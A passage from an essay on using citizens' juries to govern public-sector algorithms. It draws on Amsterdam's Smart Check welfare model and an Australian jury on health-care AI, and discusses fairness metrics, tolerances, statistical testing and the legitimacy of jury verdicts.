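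The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they corrected this, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each investigation-worthy case counts 1.25 times in the Western group and 0.83 times in the non-Western group, both groups have the equivalent of 50 such cases. The developers swap the two weights for the remaining cases. Nationality is then no longer correlated with being investigation-worthy in the training data, so the model is less likely to pick up features that merely indicate nationality.

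This worked in the tests. Wrongful flags were now about equally common among Western and non-Western applicants, and internal testing found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as expected mathematically when base rates differ. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also widened. The city did not notice the problem for parents because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

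Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate informally advising the city, had warned of a similar problem. He pointed out in a letter to officials that reducing average bias against migrants would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. A jury whose members matched the city's population on one characteristic at a time might also have missed these biases.

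### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications between the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

While developing the software, the city had also measured its own caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

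| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch applicants | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants because the training files contained so many cases worth investigating. A higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags, but the low threshold does not explain why flags now fell more heavily on Dutch applicants.

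Chance may have contributed to the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a relative gap of 22% would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. A pilot of this size could easily leave the city unsure whether the model was biased, and Openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

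The two accounts disagree about how well the software selected applications for investigation. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' analysis found that the model led to more investigations, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. That would mean more needless investigations, so the two accounts cannot both be right about the same comparison.

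The city and the journalists may be using different baselines. Lighthouse Reports says the software completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would leave only earlier human results for comparison, but the joint investigation says a person also reviewed each application. The journalists' version is better supported because they published their code and the totals behind their analysis, while the city's account gives no figures. However, they relied on the city to run their tests, and when it did, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

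Early in November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project, because the city had not shown that the software was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed in April 2024, though Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to that autumn. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on Smart Check, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. That would have paid for about eight citizens' juries at the average cost in the OECD's collection.

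### Whether the council was right

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the outcome, and said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed a pilot. The council predicted that the software might discriminate when the city's other advisers approved of it. It was less accurate about how this would happen, because it had blamed variables such as year of birth, and bias emerged after the developers had removed them.

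Its other objections did not depend on the pilot's results. Even a model with identical error rates for every group would have processed thousands of people's data to find a few irregularities. Amnesty International takes a similar view of such systems in general, and wants government use of risk-profiling algorithms banned and agencies to stop using them now, without waiting for the law (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

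De Koning doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. In his view, there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and members feared another scandal. Sanders and Young predicted a similar reaction, in which officials discount what people say because of how they say it. De Koning also joined the project only after the reweighting, when the council had already withdrawn. The members had been specific enough about the variables that the developers changed the model.

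He may still be right that no version would have won them over. The council's members and other advocates were more concerned about the cost of living, the paperwork needed to keep a benefit and the city's distrust of claimants. A more accurate way of choosing whom to investigate addressed none of these. An agency can learn from such a refusal that the people affected reject the system's purpose, which is important to know. But it learns very little about which errors they would find most tolerable if the system went ahead anyway.

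A stronger objection, from Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is that when the project ended the city went back to its caseworkers, whose screening its own analysis had found to be biased. In the published comparisons, the caseworkers and the pilot were both biased against women and Dutch applicants. Stopping the software may therefore have changed little about who gets wrongly investigated, although the size of the two biases in the same period is unknown. When journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the council had always said it was there.

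The city has been slower to examine bias in its staff than in its software. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot fully prevent bias, since everyone has some. The letter announced a pilot that would add random checks to the checks staff make in response to warning signs. The city could also have used random checks to test Smart Check.

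The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. The fraud unit of the UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others, according to an internal analysis described in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The social affairs minister has called for an investigation.

### What a random jury might have changed

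The best time for a jury would have been the summer of 2022, after the first test and before the reweighting. The organiser could have shown jurors the four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants next to the caseworkers' record, and asked which inequality mattered most. The project team had asked the Participation Council about only one plan, but a jury could also have considered ideas that came up elsewhere. IJmker and a colleague talked about spending the money on staff who would have personal contact with residents, and de Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

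A jury's answer would also have been harder to attribute to one group's grievances. If 18 randomly selected residents had heard both sides and voted 15 to 3 to stop, de Koning could not have explained the result by pointing to the Participation Council's history with the welfare department. If they had voted to continue with conditions, the city would have had public support for the pilot, and the council would have had to respond to the jurors' reasons.

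But a jury of ordinary residents would have known much less about welfare than the council did. Recipients make up roughly one in twenty of Amsterdam's adults, so a jury of 24 drawn from all adults would have had about a one in three chance of including none. A full Participation Council had at least five seats for clients. The city could have drawn jurors only from recipients, but they would still have needed time to learn what van der Vliet already knew, and officials might have dismissed their verdict as they did the council's.

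A jury might also have been less free to reject the algorithm altogether. The Participation Council could tell the city to stop because nobody controlled what the council could say. A body that commissions a jury can leave rejection out of the jury's charge, much as the researchers in Brussels did.

A standing council should also be able to follow a project that lasts four years, but Amsterdam's withdrew in March 2022 and had no part in the reweighting or the pilot. On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the executive proposed abolishing the standing council, and the city council agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not connect the decision with Smart Check. Under the rules that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) adopted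 for a successor body, the old council's former members cannot join, so the new body would lose any knowledge of algorithms they had gained unless it called them as witnesses.

In 2022, the city could have combined the Participation Council with a citizens' jury. The council could have proposed options, suggested witnesses and checked that the briefing made sense to people on welfare, and the jury could then have voted. That would have kept the council's experience without leaving the decision to people whom officials expected to say no. Combining them would not have prevented the reversal in the pilot. If the jurors had chosen equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants, the reweighted model would have come close to meeting their standard in the tests. The bias in the pilot appeared about a year later, long after the jury would have disbanded.

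## From a jury's verdict to a setting in a running system

Somebody has to turn the jurors' verdict from words into the numbers that software uses, and then check, for as long as the system runs, that it does what the jurors asked. One check before launch is not enough, because bias can change direction once a system is in use, as it did in Amsterdam between the tests and the live pilot.

### The Australian jury on AI in health care

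The Australian jury that Frost and colleagues examined with their C-JuRI checklist met in 2023 to consider the use of AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) reproduce its recommendations word for word in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

The Sortition Foundation posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households, and 109 eligible people replied. People who developed AI, had clinical jobs or could not speak English in a group were not eligible. An algorithm drew 31 people, using quotas for gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two withdrew and one replacement joined, leaving 30 jurors, who each received 1,015 Australian dollars. The process took 18 days, the last three in Sydney. Two jurors were too ill to attend the Sydney sessions, so 28 made the final decisions.

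The jurors watched talks by four experts, all co-authors of the paper, who had reviewed each other's drafts. In Sydney they wrote recommendations in small groups and revised them together. A recommendation went into the report only if at least 24 jurors (86% of those present) supported it.

Fifteen recommendations passed, 13 of them unanimously. The jurors wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it. They also wanted training for health workers before they use a system, compulsory monitoring and auditing, and a public education programme.

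The jury made only one recommendation under the heading of fairness and bias, that access to AI in health care should be "the universal right of all Australians". Two jurors had doubts about extending rights beyond citizens and residents. Under another heading, the jury recommended that training data be "adequately representative and inclusive". One juror objected to making mixed datasets mandatory, because specialised data might serve minorities better. All the other recommendations had unanimous support.

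An engineer could not derive a setting from either requirement. A right of access does not determine whom the software may misdiagnose, and "representative" leaves open which groups the data must cover and how many records each group needs. The jury came closer to a testable standard when it required systems to "perform equal to or better than current standard health care practice", but software could meet that standard on average and still fail it for a minority group. Suppose clinicians find 80% of cancers in every group, while the software finds 90% in a majority group with nine-tenths of the cases and 60% in a minority group with the rest. The software would then find 87% of cancers overall.

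The organisers had asked a general question, without naming a particular system or offering options to choose from, so they had no reason to expect a number. Carter and colleagues add that jurors had limited time to work on the wording. The 24-vote rule probably also made general statements easier to pass, because any five of the 28 jurors could block a recommendation, and people tend to disagree more about figures than about principles.

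The jury has had some influence, mostly through its organisers. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two results: a 12-member consumer panel on AI, and an invitation for Carter to join a New South Wales government taskforce and help carry out the recommendations. The professional college for radiologists had promised to respond publicly and send its response to every juror, but the university's list does not mention a response.

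A year later, the federal health department reviewed its own laws on AI, and the jury's organisers made a submission. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) lists the jury's paper in its references but does not discuss it. The department concluded that its laws probably needed only minor and technical amendments, and did not propose a charter. More than 70% of those who answered the relevant consultation question wanted a dedicated body to oversee AI in health care, much as the jury had.

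Sullivan and Pointon (2024) warned in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial published alongside the jury's results, that the real value would depend on timely and systematic implementation. An Irish jury on the same subject has since made 25 recommendations and, according to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*, wrote an open letter asking two ministers for a regulator. Juries given a broad question seem to ask for new institutions, which governments can take years to create.

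### Six decisions after the vote

The welfare office could ask a narrower question and get a more usable answer. Suppose 15 of its 18 jurors vote for the sentence "Honest people in both groups should run about the same risk of being investigated." The office still has to choose a metric, name the groups, set a tolerance and thresholds, and test and monitor the result.

Judging by their words, the jurors meant the false positive rate, but the office cannot calculate it unless it also investigates some of the claims the software passes. An analyst might use the false positive share instead and change the verdict without meaning to. If the software wrongly flagged 12% of all the people in each group, the office could report perfect equality, even though an honest person's risk of investigation would be 20% in A and 15% in B.

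Jurors and developers may also mean different things by the same technical word. Bosri and colleagues found that people regarded unfair or manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy. If jurors asked for "accuracy" and a developer maximised the share of correct predictions, the jurors could get the opposite of what they wanted.

The verdict mentions two groups, but honest people also differ by sex, age and whether they have children. Three yes-or-no characteristics produce eight groups. Developers usually check for unfairness by the characteristics that discrimination law protects, but laypeople may want to protect others. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide how to judge the fairness of a credit-rating model. Participants wanted to check for unfairness by gender and age, but also by whether applicants had a telephone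 and what the loan was for. Twenty chose different fairness metrics for different characteristics.

"About the same risk" needs a tolerance, meaning the largest difference allowed between groups. Luo and colleagues found average tolerances of about 3% to 6% for the most common combinations of characteristic and metric, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Developers commonly allow a difference of 10%. If the welfare office adopted that figure out of habit, an honest person in A could face a 20% risk and one in B a 10% risk, which few jurors would call about the same.

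Developers can then use old claims to find thresholds that keep the gap within the tolerance, but many pairs of thresholds will do so. The jurors' statement limits the difference in risk between the groups but not the risk itself. An official could set the risk to honest people in both groups at 5% or at 40% and claim to be following the jury either way.

Jurors settle more of this if they vote for a row in a menu, such as Option 2, because the row gives the number of wrongful flags and missed claims in each group. They would still need to set a tolerance and say which other groups to check. The organiser could also bring the jurors back for half a day before launch, show them how many people the final settings would affect, and ask whether this is what they meant.

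### Inferring the numbers from jurors' choices

Some researchers would skip the words and work out people's values from their choices. The simplest version relies on a link between values and thresholds. Suppose a juror thinks that a wrongful investigation is k times as bad as a missed faulty claim, and that the software gives a claim a probability p of being faulty. The expected harm of investigating is k × (1 − p), and the expected harm of passing the claim is p. Investigating does less harm when

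p > k / (k + 1)

A juror who thinks a wrongful investigation is three times as bad as a missed claim would want a threshold of 75%, while one who thinks the reverse would want 25%. This works only if the software's probabilities are reliable.

Few people can say what their k is, but they may be able to say which of two sets of results they prefer. Metric elicitation uses a series of such choices to find the number. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the first test with real users, in which ten people chose between systems for diagnosing cancer. In each round, a participant answered four questions comparing the results of five thresholds, and the tool discarded half of the remaining range. It stopped after five rounds, when the range was narrow enough.

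Participants' choices implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and for six of the ten the figure was six or seven. The researchers then presented 15 random pairs, and for nine participants the inferred values correctly predicted at least 87% of the choices. None of the ten could confidently put a number on how much worse a missed cancer was, so the method found values they could not have stated directly. But all ten were aged 25 to 28 and highly educated, and the researchers had no other method to compare with theirs.

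Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) had already extended the idea to groups in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*. Their formula has two parts:

total cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of gaps between groups

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much a person cares about equality compared with the overall number of errors. The person first chooses between options in which all groups fare equally well, so the answers depend only on how bad they consider each type of error. They then compare options with different gaps between groups, and finally weigh errors against gaps. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. The groups must not overlap, and the analyst has to know them in advance, so the method cannot show that jurors are worried about a group nobody listed.

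Numbers inferred in this way leave out jurors' reasons. A juror may prefer Option 2 to Option 1 because of the totals, because it treats honest people in both groups alike, or because it involves fewer investigations. Hiranandani and colleagues' formula could capture a wish for equal treatment, but it has no term for a juror who doubts the office's definition of a faulty claim or would rather hire more caseworkers. It also treats a 20-point gap as twice as bad as a 10-point gap, although a juror may see nothing wrong with small gaps but reject large ones.

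Reasons are also useful when circumstances change. If the office found a better model next year, an inferred weight would show how to trade one kind of error against another. A reason such as "nobody should face an investigation because of their neighbours' mistakes" would also help the office decide whether to use postcodes. Other jurors can also challenge a reason, which is hard to do with a number such as a λ of 0.4.

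Averaging jurors' numbers may produce a setting that none of them wants. If half the jurors favour a threshold of 25% and half favour 75%, the average is 50%. Such splits are realistic. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports a crowdsourced survey in which people's preferences about a job-matching system fell into five clusters. Two clusters had no particular preference for fairness metrics, and the other three disagreed about which ones mattered.

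The method would be more useful before a discussion than instead of one. Each juror could make the comparisons alone, see what their choices imply, and then explain or change them. Participants in Ali and colleagues' test said a description of how each mistake harms people would have made choosing easier, and witnesses can give a jury that description.

### Can the office tell whether it has complied?

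Suppose the jurors learn how hard it is to count honest people, agree to use the false positive share, and allow a gap of up to two percentage points. The office tries the software on 800 claimants from each group. It wrongly flags 80 people in A (10%) and 100 in B (12.5%), so the gap is 2.5 points, which looks like a breach. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one pilot to another, is

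√(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.125 × 0.875 / 800) = 0.016

or about 1.6 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, 3.1 points. The true gap could therefore be as large as 5.6 points, or the software could be slightly harder on A than on B. The pilot cannot show whether the office has complied.

The table shows how precision improves with more people. The last column gives the chance that a pilot would detect any gap, by the usual statistical standard, if the true rates were 10% and 12.5%.

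| People in each group | Standard error | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 35% |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 61% |
| 2,500 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 98% |

A pilot with 800 people in each group would miss this gap about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeded the permitted two points, the office would need about 63,000 people in each group, which is more than the total number of welfare recipients in Amsterdam. Comparisons between smaller groups would be even less precise. If the office divided its 1,600 claimants into eight groups of 200, the margin of error for a comparison between any two would be about 6.2 points.

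The outcome of the pilot therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the office may go ahead unless the data clearly show a breach, almost any system will pass a small pilot. If the office has to show that the gap is within two points, no system could pass a pilot of this size, because the margin of error alone is larger than that. Statisticians can explain the two rules, but choosing between them means deciding whether claimants or the office should bear the risk while the size of the gap is uncertain. The jury should make that choice as well as set the tolerance. It might let the office start with a limited number of claims and require a decision once the office has data on 5,000 people in each group.

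### What the office promises in advance

None of this matters if the office can ignore the verdict. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power an authority has handed over to a democratic process such as a citizens' jury. The right-hand column applies the scale to the welfare office.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
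|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Officials set the threshold |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Officials interpret the jury's recommendations |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The jury's threshold takes effect unless officials veto it under rules they published beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The jury's threshold takes effect if it is lawful and technically possible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A new binding jury meets whenever the gap between groups grows too large |
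| 5 | Governs the process itself | Citizens also control when and how juries meet |

The Australian jury was at level 1. From level 2 upwards, the authority must be able to apply the verdict directly, so a jury that produces only principles cannot get beyond level 1, whatever the authority promises. Giving a jury power therefore also requires turning its verdict into numbers.

Ovadya and colleagues distinguish an authority's commitment from its ability to bind itself. The welfare office might promise in good faith to adopt the jury's threshold, then find that its contract lets only the vendor change the model. They also warn against raising the level when the process is poor, because the authority may bind itself to a bad decision. For example, a 10 to 8 vote by badly briefed jurors should not be binding.

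Level 2 seems about right for a single threshold. Before inviting jurors, the office would promise to adopt the chosen option within perhaps three months and publish the only grounds on which it could refuse, such as illegality or a cost above a stated limit. Level 3 is risky for both sides, because the office would have to carry out a verdict from a very small group and the jurors would depend on the developers to be honest about what was technically possible. An independent engineer should check any claim that the office cannot do what the jury asked.

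Under Ireland's formal procedure for citizens' assemblies, a parliamentary committee examines the recommendations and reports to the government. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and notes that governments may also have to publish a timetable and give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. A duty to give reasons doesn't force an agency to act, but it would have made it harder for the Australian health department to list the jury's paper without discussing it.

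### Calling the jury back

A verdict can go out of date when the office retrains the model, the law changes or different people start claiming benefits. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have permanent citizens' panels, and a city with one could ask it to monitor an algorithm. Its members would build knowledge that a new jury lacks, but they might grow used to the officials they are supposed to check.

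The office could instead decide beforehand what would trigger a new jury. Some triggers are easy to define, such as a new version of the model or the passing of two years. A trigger based on measured bias is harder to define because chance can set it off. Suppose the office measures the gap every quarter with 800 people in each group and reconvenes the jury if the gap exceeds two points. Even if the software treated both groups alike, this would happen in about one quarter out of five, and at least once in 60% of years. Combining four quarters of data would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a year, but a real bias could continue for months before anyone acted on it.

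Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would decide on everyone's behalf whether organisations may use personal data for a given purpose. An assembly could accept the use, reject it or accept it with conditions, and its recommendations would need the support of at least 75% of members. Regulators and companies that did not follow a recommendation would have to explain why and consider holding another assembly. A new assembly, with new members, would also meet whenever the technology or the rules changed.

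Conditional consent would suit the welfare office. Jurors could, for example, accept the software for 18 months, provided that the office publishes the gap between groups and stops using the software if the gap exceeds their tolerance. They could also refuse the software altogether, which the juries in Britain and Brussels could not do. But nobody has yet held a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues developed the idea using two invented cases and had an expert on mini-publics review them.

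A determined company could also exploit the proposal, because it allows a company to submit a revised plan to a new assembly after a refusal. Suppose 60% of the public would support the plan, short of the required 75%. An assembly of 20 randomly chosen people would still approve it by chance about 13% of the time, and a company that asked five times would have a 49% chance of at least one approval. A welfare office could do the same with juries. The rules should therefore require a real change in the plan before another vote, and new members should see why the previous ones refused.

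### What a jury may not authorise

A jury cannot make unlawful discrimination lawful. Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, and the law allows few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, which is lawful only if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

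These rules could affect both of the welfare office's options. Under Option 2, the office would set a lower threshold for B than for A. If A and B were ethnic groups, someone in B could be investigated over a score the office would have ignored in A, and could complain of direct discrimination. If the office kept a single threshold, honest people in A could complain of indirect discrimination, because they run a much higher risk of investigation than those in B. The jury's reasons might help the office argue that its choice was proportionate, but a court would decide that for itself. If the lawyer who checks the menu removes an option, jurors should hear why.

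In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A jury on recruitment software there therefore could not choose separate thresholds for these groups, although Rodolfa and colleagues found that this method worked well in several public programmes.

Legal benchmarks do not settle the jury's question either. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in American employment law, officials look for possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. In the welfare pilot, 90% of people in A and 87.5% in B avoided a wrongful flag, a ratio of 97%, which would pass easily. Jurors who saw only that ratio might think there was nothing to discuss, even though people in B were 25% more likely than people in A to be wrongly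 flagged.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the welfare office's, and in August 2028 for others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

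The duties for these systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, have not changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. None of the duties specifies how large a gap between groups an agency may accept, so a jury would still have to decide that. Discrimination law already applies, and an agency that convened a jury now could not use the later deadline to excuse breaking that law.

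## Why people outside the room should accept the verdict

Suppose 12 of the welfare office's 18 jurors choose Option 2, which gives honest people in both groups the same risk of investigation. For an honest claimant in group B, that risk rises from one in eight to one in five. The claimant did not elect the jurors and cannot vote them out. Even if the law lets the office adopt the verdict, the claimant can ask why the opinion of 12 strangers should count for more than the claimant's own.

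### What could give the jurors authority

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, argues that a random sample of people who have heard the evidence shows what the whole public would think if it had heard the same evidence. In a 2011 deliberative poll, held when the Japanese government was considering individual pension funds, support for the idea fell from 69% to 29% after participants thought about the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin thinks a government that wants to follow public opinion should follow the second figure. But a 12 to 6 vote on a jury is much weaker evidence than a poll of a few hundred people, because chance alone could easily produce that split.

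The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases the case on equality. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a share in power, whereas few people have a realistic chance of winning an election. But even if a city of 100,000 adults held ten juries of 24 every year, someone who lived there for 50 years would have only about a one in nine chance of ever serving. People who aren't selected also have no say in the particular decision that affects them.

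Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren start from the fact that nobody has time to study every issue. As Lafont (2020) describes their proposal in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, people with no opinion on a referendum question would follow a mini-public's recommendation. These people could trust the recommendation because the mini-public's members are ordinary citizens who have taken the time to consider the question.

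### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks these arguments cannot justify letting a mini-public decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she observes that supporters want a mini-public to both improve people's judgement, as a filter, and reflect the population, as a mirror.

1. If jurors deserve power because they judge well, there is no particular reason to choose a cross-section of the public. A panel of experts might judge better, and so might a jury that included foreigners or left out anyone with a stake in the result.
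2. If they deserve power because they resemble everyone else, they have to share other people's values and aims as well as being ordinary citizens. But the public disagrees about values, so a representative jury will disagree too, and its majority cannot resemble everybody.
3. An outsider could read the jury's report to find out whether the majority's reasons are convincing. Anyone who does that is relying on their own judgement and no longer needs to trust the jury.
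4. The jurors resemble the public as a whole only when they arrive. The evidence then changes their minds, which is the purpose of the exercise, so by the end their views may differ from those of people who haven't heard it.

Lafont concludes that a binding verdict demands "blind deference", by which she means deferring to people without any reason to expect that they will decide as you would if you had thought about the matter with the relevant information. Someone who knows little about a subject can still avoid blind deference. For example, a voter who understands nothing about pensions can sensibly follow a party that shares their values. But someone with good reason to think a jury is usually right may still be deferring blindly, because the right answer could conflict with what they care about.

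Following a jury in this way can also mislead everyone else. Lafont imagines a referendum in which a proposal gets 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion copied the mini-public. Opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public support.

The objection also has a practical side. The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed that a commission including a representative group of citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians cannot exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that the public would remain just as easy to anger, because nobody would have persuaded them. She thinks European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have come to reject it, and that no commission could provide the same protection. A jury's threshold for welfare investigations could be equally fragile, because the first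 newspaper story about a large fraud that the software missed would reach thousands of people who had never heard the jurors' reasons.

### How far the replies succeed

Fishkin replies that outsiders need not follow a jury blindly, because organisers can publish the reasons that changed jurors' minds. Ideally, he would like everyone to deliberate, and he has proposed a national holiday on which the state would pay people to do so. Until that happens, he considers a well-informed sample second best. No city would hold a public holiday to set one threshold, so a sample is the realistic option for the welfare office. Lafont accepts second-best methods in general, but doubts that a country can move towards self-government by asking most people to obey a few.

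The political theorist Robert Goodin replies with a result from Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, who proved that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Goodin asks whether someone who accepts majority decisions for that reason is deferring blindly. Lafont agrees that they are not, because they have some reason to expect decisions they would endorse.

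That concession weakens the objection. If 15 of 18 randomly selected jurors choose Option 2, an outsider who has no idea what they themselves would have thought has more reason to expect to agree with the 15 than with the 3. Lafont's claim that people have no more reason to identify with a mini-public's majority than with its minority is hard to reconcile with the answer to Goodin. But the statistical argument works only for people who don't know how they differ from the average juror, and the honest claimant in group B does know. If the jury included no one in that position, the claimant could learn little from even a unanimous vote about what they would have concluded.

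Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, holds that deference is not blind if citizens have authorised a body to decide and can withdraw that authority. Lafont answers that people could also authorise a dictator on those terms, and nobody would call the result a democracy. The comparison seems unfair to a jury that makes one decision within published limits and then disbands. It would better fit a permanent panel that set the thresholds for every system a city used.

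Lafont would keep mini-publics and have campaigners use them to challenge majority opinion, by showing that a representative group came round to an unpopular view after hearing the evidence. The verdict would then start a public argument. This suits claimants who want to change people's minds about welfare investigations, but the office has to use some threshold while the argument continues.

### People who never heard the arguments

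In *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, the political scientist John Parkinson (2003) describes a problem within the theory itself. On the standard view, a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it has taken part in deliberation and, on reflection, assents to it. That cannot happen in a large society. Even a city of 100,000 could not hold such a discussion about one piece of software, so no verdict on it would be fully legitimate by this standard.

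Parkinson's thesis, *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, proposes representation and publicity as two links between the people in the room and those outside. For the welfare jury, representation would mean that claimants could identify somebody who had spoken for them, such as a witness from a claimants' organisation. A juror picked by lottery would be a poor substitute, because claimants cannot instruct or replace jurors. Publicity would mean that outsiders could follow the arguments while there was still time to answer them. Publishing a report after the vote achieves much less, since arguments that persuade people in a small forum do not easily persuade people outside it.

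### Public reasons for a fairness measure

A claimant might accept a decision because of the reasons for it, whoever made it. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, develops this idea for AI systems. Each fairness measure favours some people's interests over others', so Wong regards the choice between them as political and thinks those affected should have a say. Since reasonable people will go on disagreeing, they need a procedure that even those who disagree can accept as fair. Wong adapts one that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for rationing health care. It has four conditions:

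- Publicity: the organisation publishes its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language how the system will affect different groups.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all accept, would consider relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the organisation can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
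- Regulation: a public authority makes sure that organisations meet the other three conditions.

Critics complain that "fair-minded" is too vague to rule anything out, so Wong considers the philosopher Gabriele Badano's stricter version of the relevance condition. Under this version, decision-makers would look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and could not override those people's claims by appealing to overall efficiency.

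The strict version gives definite answers for the welfare office. Under Option 1, honest people in group A have the strongest complaint, since one in three of them faces an investigation. Under Option 2, no honest person faces a risk above one in five. If the office kept Option 1 but hired caseworkers to remove half of the wrongful flags, the highest risk would fall to one in six. Badano's test would favour this third arrangement because the people with the strongest complaint would be better off than under Option 2, even though group A's risk would still be higher than group B's.

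The same test also supports ending investigations altogether, because no honest claimant would then face any risk. At 1,000 euros for each of the 600 faulty claims, the cost would be 6 euros per adult in the city, and nobody's complaint about 6 euros is as strong as an honest claimant's complaint about weeks without income. Few voters would accept that result, and people would probably make more faulty claims once they knew nobody was checking. The office has to be allowed to count the total cost at some point, but the test includes no rule for when.

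Wong's other conditions are easier to adopt, and they rule out some shortcuts. One research team asked people online to vote on which data an algorithm could fairly use, and Wong objects that counting preferences involves no exchange of reasons. Jurors do exchange reasons, but people outside the room would not see them if the office published only a 12 to 6 result. The office would also need to publish the jurors' reasons, including those of the six who lost.

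An appeal would let outsiders add reasons that no juror had considered. For example, a claimant in group B might show that investigators had recorded late letters as faulty claims, which made the jury's figures wrong. Lafont defends constitutional courts on similar grounds, because they give the losing party specific reasons it can use to reopen the question later. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, also holds that organisations owe people a justification for automated decisions about them, and uses the ideal of public reason to work out what kind of justification is adequate.

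### The case against democratising AI

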